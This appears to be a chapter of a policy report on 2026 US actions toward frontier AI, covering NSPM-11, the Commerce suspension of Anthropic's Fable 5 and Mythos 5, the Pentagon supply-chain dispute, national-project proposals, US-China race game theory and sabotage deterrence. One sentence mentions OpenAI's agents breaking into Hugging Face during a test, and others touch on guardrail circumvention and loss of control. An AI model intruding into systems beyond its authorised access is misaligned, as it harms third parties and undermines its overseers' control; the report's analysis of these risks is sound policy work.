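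Three days later President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers military and intelligence uses of AI. It told agencies to make the most advanced commercial models available to their staff "without delay", to ensure that no company could switch off or materially change a system in use without the government's approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against these policies. An agency can exempt a company for up to a year. It reports the exemption to two of the president's advisers, but the memorandum does not require a report to Congress. A classified annex was due within 90 days.

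The memorandum forbids using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance and makes commanders responsible for obeying that rule. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's promises about civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Outsiders will struggle to settle that disagreement because they can't read the annex.

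The directive came a week after the memorandum, at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was on general release, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, had gone to a smaller group.

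Anthropic turned off both models for everyone. The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally opposes government intervention, argues that the company had no alternative. People open accounts with an email address, without showing a passport, and can easily disguise their location. An American user could also pass the model's answers to a foreigner.

Officials feared that users could get round the models' security guardrails, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argues that the weakness gave users nothing that other public models didn't already offer, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but through a transparent process set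 out in law.

This account comes from a company that was losing business and had its reputation for safety to defend. The government published no evidence to check it against, so secrecy left the public relying mainly on the party with the most to gain from playing down the problem. Anthropic also says that officials had joined in weeks of testing before Fable 5 came out. If that is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because early access did not prevent the emergency.

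Within a week, on 18 June, a bipartisan group of House members asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain the legal and technical basis for the directive, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Albergotti and Smith (2026), *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Semafor). Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government had approved who would use it.

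Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Other developers could learn little from that word about the standard they would have to meet.

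### The law behind the directive

Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a general rule requires, as Lawfare explains. The department had used these letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips to China, according to Just Security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

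The letter applied to people inside the country through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Congress exempted decisions under that Act from most of ordinary administrative procedure law, including the usual route to judicial review. A company that objects must therefore argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them, which is harder than showing that their reasons were poor.

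Independent lawyers disagreed about whether the directive was lawful. Lawfare, writing before the letter became public, thought there was at least a "facially plausible" legal framework. An essay in the Harvard Law Review's online pages is more sceptical. Claude's users receive its answers, while the model itself stays on servers. An answer containing controlled technology might count as a release to the user, but the letter restricted the models and did not mention answers. Commerce may have been targeting answers that foreigners could obtain in future, but its own export bureau has said that potential access is not a release.

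An export lawyer made the best case for the government in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The lawyer argues that if officials believe a weakness could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This is persuasive for a short suspension, as long as someone does settle the dispute. The department and the company reached an agreement after 18 days of talks, which was quick and probably better for customers than a lawsuit. But the agreement left open whether the government has the power to suspend access, and officials can use that power again before a court decides.

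### The Pentagon's supply chain label

According to Forethought, the terms on which a company supplies a government are among the more durable checks on that government. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what can happen when a company insists on its terms.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for them but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

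Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. He then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered that Anthropic's products be removed within 180 days.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a memorandum. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts his argument that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights. Michael also doubted that the software would keep working when soldiers needed it, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

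Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law treats as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by any person, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
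| Whether it could act before hearing Anthropic | No, it had shown no urgency | Yes, a hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | The designation is void | The designation stands |

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had little evidence. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. Anthropic could not access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings people can't inspect, but still maintained that it could not trust the company. Lin also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since a firm can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

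The appeals court majority in Washington replied that the lack of a back door did not matter much, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. Every supplier has this influence, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal set it apart, and the majority thought that was reason enough. Their opinion, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), called the prospect of a model shutting down during an operation "deeply sobering".

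The AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. Elected officials should decide how to fight a war. That is a strong reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a much weaker one for forbidding a contractor from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

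In her dissent from the Washington ruling, Judge Karen Henderson worried that the next supplier would know that refusing the Pentagon's terms might bring it the same label. Competition offers limited protection. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, so having several developers freed the government from dependence on any one of them but also made it easier to replace the one that objected. Accident reporting may suffer too, since Michael also runs the new reporting process.

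The courts moved more slowly than the Pentagon. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon's 180 days ran out on 2 September, three weeks before the court ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Samuel Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude under one law, although a court has struck down its label under the other.

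### Whether military use lowers safety standards

Anthropic had told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Under "any lawful use", the test is whether a use is legal, not whether the model is reliable enough for it. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had warned of something similar a year earlier in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025).

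Their argument is about risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone must act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped to develop this kind of analysis for nuclear power. He proposed a ceiling, rather than a target, of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. In a country of 340 million where everyone was exposed, that would allow up to 34,000 deaths a year. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should measure a risk and leave the public and its representatives to decide whether it is acceptable.

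Nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap themselves. These groups point to an arms race with China and to speculative existential risks, and use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" more loosely than safety engineers do. Armed forces then adopt systems that would fail the older tests. This could reduce security, since unreliable models in weapons and power grids would give an enemy more weaknesses to exploit.

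The events of 2026 support part of this. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. But in the Anthropic dispute, officials pressed for accepting more risk while the AI company argued for caution, nearly the reverse of the roles Khlaaf and Myers West describe.

It is also hard to show that any reliability threshold has fallen, because the failure rates the Pentagon accepted before and accepts now are not public. A contract that permits a use doesn't oblige the military to attempt it, and the Pentagon has its own directive on testing and reviewing autonomous weapons. NSPM-11 requires reliable systems and standard methods for testing them, though some of those methods may be classified. It also orders a revision of the weapons directive that the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks could radically change American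 policy.

The Fable directive moved the threshold in the opposite direction. In one week, the government told its own forces to adopt the most advanced models quickly, then withdrew such a model from the public over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. Securitisation seems to have made officials more tolerant of risks from their own use of AI and less tolerant of risks from everyone else's.

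Khlaaf and Myers West also put too much faith in the nuclear precedent. They write that broad democratic deliberation largely set American safety thresholds, even during the Cold War. That may be true of civilian power stations, but it was not true of the weapons programme. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission assured people living downwind of its Nevada test site that the fallout was not dangerous. In 1990 Congress apologised and set up a fund to compensate those who had developed certain cancers.

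### Secrets from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the commission its control over information. Officials normally have to decide that a document is secret, but under the Act, all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material to generate power was "restricted data" from the moment it existed, unless the commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule also applied to private citizens. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

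Congress built some oversight into the law. It gave the programme to a civilian commission instead of the army, and required the commission to keep a joint committee of 18 legislators "fully and currently informed". Congress had known far less about the Manhattan Project. However, the committee's members became some of nuclear energy's strongest supporters, and other legislators lacked the information to challenge them. The commission also promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety until the mid-1970s.

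The harm to allies came partly from secrecy inside the American government. Britain had merged its bomb project with the American one during the war, and in 1944 Roosevelt had promised Churchill that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. Hardly anyone in Congress knew of the agreement. When a spy scandal in Canada made legislators more anxious about leaks, they passed a law barring the exchange of atomic information with every other country. Senator Brien McMahon, the law's sponsor, later told Churchill that there would have been no such law if Congress had seen the agreement.

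Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and tested it in 1952. Britain and the United States fully resumed their cooperation only in 1958, after Congress amended the law. Britain had spent those years duplicating work that its scientists had helped to start. The restrictions didn't keep the bomb from the Soviet Union either, because its spies had already passed on the most valuable secrets. Klaus Fuchs, one of the most important of those spies, had come to America with the British team, so the United States had reason to fear sharing.

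The Fable directive made no exception for allies. It barred British staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test the model's safeguards, along with every other foreigner. They were shut out for less than three weeks, whereas Britain had waited 12 years for atomic cooperation to resume. The Commerce Department was dealing with a product that hundreds of millions of people used and a company that could complain in public, but a secret government project would have no customers and no owner free to object.

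## National projects and the race between the United States and China

Secrecy and weaker oversight might be justified if a national project made the country safer. Supporters argue that such a project would speed up American AI development and protect it from theft, and that it could put the United States far enough ahead of China to slow down when the work became dangerous.

### The case for one American project

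Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this case in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that states would compete mainly over superintelligence and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. A single project could use all of the country's advanced chips for one training run, instead of dividing them among several companies. The state could also guard the project with its own counter-intelligence officers. With a comfortable lead, the project could stop for some months to work on safety and still finish first.

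That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission brought the idea to Congress. The Commission is an advisory body that reports on what trade with China means for national security (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). This was the first of 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, and the Commission wanted the Pentagon to give the work a "DX" rating, which puts a programme's orders ahead of others when supplies are short. It also wanted the government to be able to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. None of these measures would require the companies to merge, so the programme could have left several developers in business.

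Harris and Harris put more weight on theft. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they say Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer. Outsiders can't check this, though it fits RAND's view that companies can't yet stop the most capable states. After a year of studying the question, Harris and Harris also warn that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

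### What pooling does to the lead

Suppose the United States is 24 months from superintelligence and China is 30 months away. If a merger saves the Americans 4 months, the result depends on how China responds.

| | United States arrives | China arrives | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Merger, China does not respond | Month 20 | Month 30 | 10 months |
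| Merger, China saves 4 months | Month 20 | Month 26 | 6 months |
| Merger, China saves 6 months | Month 20 | Month 24 | 4 months |

Merging US developers would lengthen the country's lead over China only if it saves the United States more time than China saves by responding. China could respond by merging its own developers, spending more or stealing more from US developers.

The table also shows how long the United States could spend on safety without losing first place. It can wait until just before China arrives, in month 30 without a merger and month 24 in the last row. If China responds that strongly, the merger gives the world six fewer months to prepare. Supporters of the merger can reply that the final months are the most valuable, because researchers then have very capable systems to study and to help them. That is a good argument for the second row, which gives researchers ten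 such months instead of six, but the last row gives them only four.

Better security could still make the merger worthwhile. Suppose a theft would cut any lead to one month, and the chance of theft is 60 per cent with separate companies but 30 per cent with a merged project. The expected lead is then 3 months without the merger and 3.1 months with it, even if China saves six months. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the case for a national project may depend more on security than on pooled chips.

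A government would also need to know how big its lead was. If American intelligence could estimate when China would develop transformative AI only to within three months, the project could safely use only one month of a four-month lead.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung question whether it would spend even that. They point out that Aschenbrenner assumes Washington would want a safety agreement once it was ahead, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right aims. His argument also depends on China letting the United States finish and then accepting American terms, or on the United States being able to disarm China without unbearable losses.

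### "The Manhattan Trap", premise by premise

Katzke and Futerman don't try to establish in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence is near or that it would be hard to control. They accept the premises of people who favour a race and ask what follows from them:

1. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. It would have to arrive in a sudden leap, because rivals could match gradual progress, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence.
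2. Governments put survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. If they didn't, they would have no reason to race.
3. China's government would therefore see an American project as a threat to its survival. If it could steal the results, it would keep up. If it couldn't, it might attack.
4. Such a sudden leap would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Losing control of something stronger than any army would also be disastrous for the country that built it.
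5. Whoever did control the system would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies.
6. Each government should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should race only if it expects the other to.

Katzke and Futerman apply this argument only to a race to superintelligence and accept that the United States may pursue a general lead in technology.

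The last step is the most doubtful. The dangers in steps 3 to 5 make racing worse, but a government might still think that winning alone was better than a joint halt. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. It regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, so it goes ahead. It would hold back if it thought the chance of China building it was below 10 per cent.

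### Two games with one difference

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers not to race as long as it expects the other not to race. The tables show one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
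| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

**Trust dilemma**

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

The two games differ only in whether a country would rather win alone or have nobody race. Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Racing is worth 1 more whatever the value of p, so more trust doesn't make holding back the better choice.

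In the trust dilemma, if p is the probability that the other government holds back, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Holding back is therefore better when p is above 50 per cent. An imperfect inspection system could be enough if it convinced each government that the other was more likely than not to be complying.

The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, which nobody can measure. *The Manhattan Trap* assigns a payoff of 10 to joint restraint and 2 to racing alone, so 11 per cent trust is enough for restraint. If racing alone were worth 3.9 in the second table instead of 3, restraint would require 91 per cent trust.

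In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma in three steps. They first lower the payoff for joint racing because of the risk of catastrophe. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a winner whose rivals can copy or steal its work may not be able to dominate anyone. Joint restraint is also worth 3 at this stage, so restraint can equal racing only if a country is certain that the other will hold back. They reach a real trust dilemma only by raising the payoff for joint restraint to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers. Their conclusion therefore depends on cooperation working well, which advocates of racing doubt.

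Roussel and colleagues, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be before a pause made sense. They assume that a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A government should match its rival's pause if:

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

C is the harm from losing control, relative to the value of a safe win. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. q is the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

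With two equal countries, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a joint pause is stable once C reaches about 1.6. Pausing while the other country races makes sense only when C is above about 8.9. Between those values, the countries are in a trust dilemma.

A country with an 88 per cent chance of winning should match a pause at any value of C, but its rival should do so only when C is above about 3.6. A longer American lead would therefore make a joint pause easier for the United States to accept and harder for China. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to get ahead first and negotiate afterwards, unless the United States could offer or threaten something not included in the model.

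Dung is an author of three of these critical papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate research groups.

### What supporters of racing can reply

A government acts on what it believes about the risk. If officials think engineers will be able to control superintelligence, they may well prefer winning alone to a joint halt, and the prisoner's dilemma then correctly describes their choice. If they are wrong about the engineering, they can't learn that from game theory.

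They can also argue that slowing down achieves little, because safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this. But if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. Legislatures also need time to pass laws and governments need time to reach agreements, and neither task depends on access to better models.

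The case for restraint by only one country is much weaker. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In both payoff tables, a country that is certain its rival will race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, which supports this point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do in that case, but they argue that no rival is certain to race whatever happens, and that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely.

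The most serious practical objection is that compliance may be hard to verify. Arms control tends to fail when inspectors can't confirm that a rival is complying without learning its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a favourable case for arms control because a project would need huge data centres that satellites can see, and no economy depends on it yet. They admit that controlling AI in general would probably fail because its military and civilian uses look similar.

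That distinction has become harder to draw. The companies most likely to build superintelligence now train their best models to sell to ordinary customers, in the same data centres they might use for something more dangerous. Satellite images can show that a data centre exists, but not what its owner is training there. An agreement might therefore have to limit the largest training runs, whatever their purpose.

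### Whether China is racing

The belief that the United States and China are in an AI race predates today's chatbots. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders, warned in 2021 that China's progress should concern all Americans. By early 2025, Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China.

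Some Chinese companies do want to build superintelligence. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a plan for reaching it, backed by more than $53 billion of investment over three years. That is about $4.4 billion a quarter for all of Alibaba's cloud and AI infrastructure. Anthropic alone spent more than twice that on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

A company's ambition doesn't show what the state is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Ó hÉigeartaigh, found few signs of a race between states in 2025. Governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many of their best models. China's main AI plan that year set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, a different aim from building superintelligence first.

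In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear determined to race. They added that the American government had not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it had allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

This evidence counts mainly against an open crash programme. A secret programme would need data centres, which are hard to hide, but a state could quietly take over a company that already had them. The draft export controls of October 2026 suggest that the state is becoming more protective, but soon afterwards Moonshot released the weights of its best model, which suggests the opposite.

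The evidence suggests that Chinese companies are competing hard to build very capable AI, and that the Chinese state wants the economic benefits and some control. It doesn't show a national project to reach superintelligence first. This matters for estimating the American lead, because if China isn't yet racing, it has more room to speed up, and an American project could give it a reason to do so.

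### The Manhattan Project as a test

The original Manhattan Project began with a reasonable but mistaken belief about Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb. German chemists had split uranium in Berlin in December 1938. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, and controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. Many of the scientists who joined the American project had fled Hitler and feared that he would get the bomb first.

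In June 1942 Heisenberg and his colleagues discussed the bomb with Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer later recalled that they told him it would take three or four years, which he thought was too long to affect the war. Germany kept a small reactor programme but made no serious attempt to build a weapon. The United States was still racing Germany to the bomb, and that same summer the US Army was taking charge of a project that would employ about 125,000 people at its peak.

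By the end of 1944, the United States had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, from German scientists' papers that an American intelligence mission had captured in Strasbourg that November. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project in December because its purpose had gone, but almost everybody else stayed.

Rotblat later tried to explain why his colleagues had stayed on the project. Some wanted to find out whether the bomb would work and put off the moral question until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The project's leaders were also no longer focused on Germany. In May 1943 a committee overseeing the work had discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose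 was to subdue the Soviet Union.

A national AI project could be as hard to stop as the Manhattan Project was. Its staff would be close to a result they had worked towards for years, and its leaders could find another use for it if the Chinese threat turned out to be smaller than they had thought. The comparison is limited because the United States was still at war with Japan in 1945, which gave its leaders a military reason to continue that a peacetime project would lack.

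The Manhattan Project's security was strict, with guarded sites, censored letters and workers who often didn't know what they were making. Soviet spies got in anyway, mostly as trusted employees. Klaus Fuchs, a refugee from Germany, had already passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working in Britain, and the Americans relied on British vetting. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, offered to help Soviet agents when he was 19, and later explained that he had feared an American monopoly. Julius Rosenberg recruited his brother-in-law David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, to the Soviet network.

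Hall's motive suggests that a national AI project whose declared purpose is lasting American dominance may give some of its own staff a reason to leak.

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by the summer of 1945, but it still had to find uranium and build reactors and factories. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test in July 1945. A thief could use stolen model weights much sooner, so an AI project would need better security than the Manhattan Project to keep its lead for as long.

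The American monopoly on atomic weapons didn't produce an agreement on them either, since the Baruch Plan failed. Roggeveen, of Australia's Lowy Institute, also doubts that coming second, third or fourth mattered very much during the Cold War, when the nuclear powers did not fight one another directly. He thinks whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a greater weapon than the atomic bomb, and on whether the situation between the United States and China is more like the Second World War or the Cold War. A country has much less reason to take risks to finish first if it will be able to deter the winner.

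Critics returned to the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2026. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that people now compare AI to nuclear weapons more than to anything else, and she finds the comparison useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, much as the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But nuclear weapons harm people when a government uses them, whereas a public model would cause harm later, when strangers misused it. Nothing in nuclear history is quite like releasing such a powerful tool to everyone. Gibbons wants to give the US government more time to deal with these threats.

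Adam Tooze argues in his Caixin column that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project makes the present danger look cleaner than it is, because the new and distinctive part of the threat is AI's commercial origin. His point counts against using the Manhattan Project as a model for AI, but not necessarily against a national project, since a supporter could agree with him about the companies and conclude that the state should take over.

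### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two countries have kept talking despite their rivalry. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in 2023. In November 2024, according to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, AI Frontiers, April 2025) proposed a dialogue between US and Chinese officials and technical experts. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump, who has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", met Xi again in Shenzhen in November.

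It is less clear what the two sides agreed at the talks. Catherine Thorbecke's December 2026 column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, gives both governments' versions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more specific claim about military decisions, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included it.

| Subject | Where the claim comes from | What remains open |
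|---|---|---|
| A dialogue and an incident channel | A US announcement in September | Whether officials will use them in a crisis |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's own remarks | What the guardrails are, since he gave no details |
| AI "always under human control" | China's account of the Shenzhen talks | Which systems this covers, and who would check |
| People involved in all military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks | Whether China agrees that it made this promise |

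None of these items limits how capable a model either country may build, so the race could continue as before. If it were binding, the promise that Bessent described would be far broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, because it would cover drones and the choice of targets as well as nuclear launches. But China's phrase about human control could mean much less, and without a shared text the two governments could later disagree about what their leaders promised.

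The incident channel may be the most useful result so far, because it doesn't require much trust. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before China took it for an attack.

The two countries could also share safety methods without agreeing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did so because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Each country has a similar interest in the other keeping control of its AI, although some control methods might also help a rival build a better model.

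## Threats of sabotage and preventive attack

A government that expects to lose a race may try to wreck its rival's project. Scholars call an attack preventive if it aims to stop a future shift in power rather than an imminent enemy attack.

### Why a state might strike first

If China's leaders expected an American project to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, the United States could promise not to use it against them. But China could not enforce that promise once the United States had the advantage. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney discusses a possible remedy in which American developers would train their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor AI without the same rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint, and China would also need some way to verify the training.

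Whether an attack looks worthwhile depends on how likely the rival is to gain the advantage (d), how much of that chance an attack would remove (r), how bad domination would be (L), and the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation (C). An attack makes sense if:

d × r × L > C

If d is 50 per cent and an attack would remove 40 per cent of the danger, attacking is worthwhile only if domination would be more than five times as bad as the expected consequences of attacking. An attack that only delayed the rival might remove very little of the danger.

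Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analyse three scenarios and judge the absolute probability of war to be low. According to the RAND version of their study, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The risk also depends on whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

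Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would expect its new capabilities to make an attack cheaper and more effective. A government whose national project pulled far ahead could therefore become the attacker.

These findings create a problem for people who brief politicians. Leaders need to know how powerful AGI could be, but the more powerful they believe it to be, the more willing they may be to attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants favoured more aggressive responses if they thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it. Those responses would have required the US government to bypass its usual procedures.

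### Why one large project is an easier target

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that satellites could easily spot a single "Manhattan Project" site, which would be vulnerable to attack. If an attacker had an 80 per cent chance of disabling any one site, and the attempts were independent, its chance of disabling every site would fall from 80 per cent with one site to 33 per cent with five and 11 per cent with ten. An attacker that only wanted to delay the project would not need to disable them all.

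Merging developers doesn't necessarily put their computers in one place, since a single project could use ten data centres and separate companies could rent space in the same one. But a merger does change how rival countries see the work. A rival might assume that five companies selling chatbots are competing for customers, but it may see a government project with most of the country's best chips as a bid for dominance.

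### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to give a rival such dominance, so no state would dare to attempt it openly. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could still retaliate. Sabotage could range from covert interference and cyberattacks to open military force.

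The two kinds of deterrence work quite differently:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to giving a rival dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Delays or disables the project |
| What keeps the arrangement stable | Weapons that survive a first strike | Projects that remain open to sabotage |

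MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues think states already have the motive and the means for sabotage, so they see the choice as between unplanned attacks and a system with some rules. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, recommend that governments discuss which projects they would not tolerate, agree on inspections, and set out an escalation ladder that begins with mild responses. They also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation.

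That last recommendation conflicts with efforts to prevent weight theft. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM might oppose RAND's security level 5, because weaker security would let rivals see what a project was doing and disrupt it without using missiles. But weaker security would also make the weights easier to steal, including by states with no interest in keeping the peace.

### What deterrence by sabotage needs

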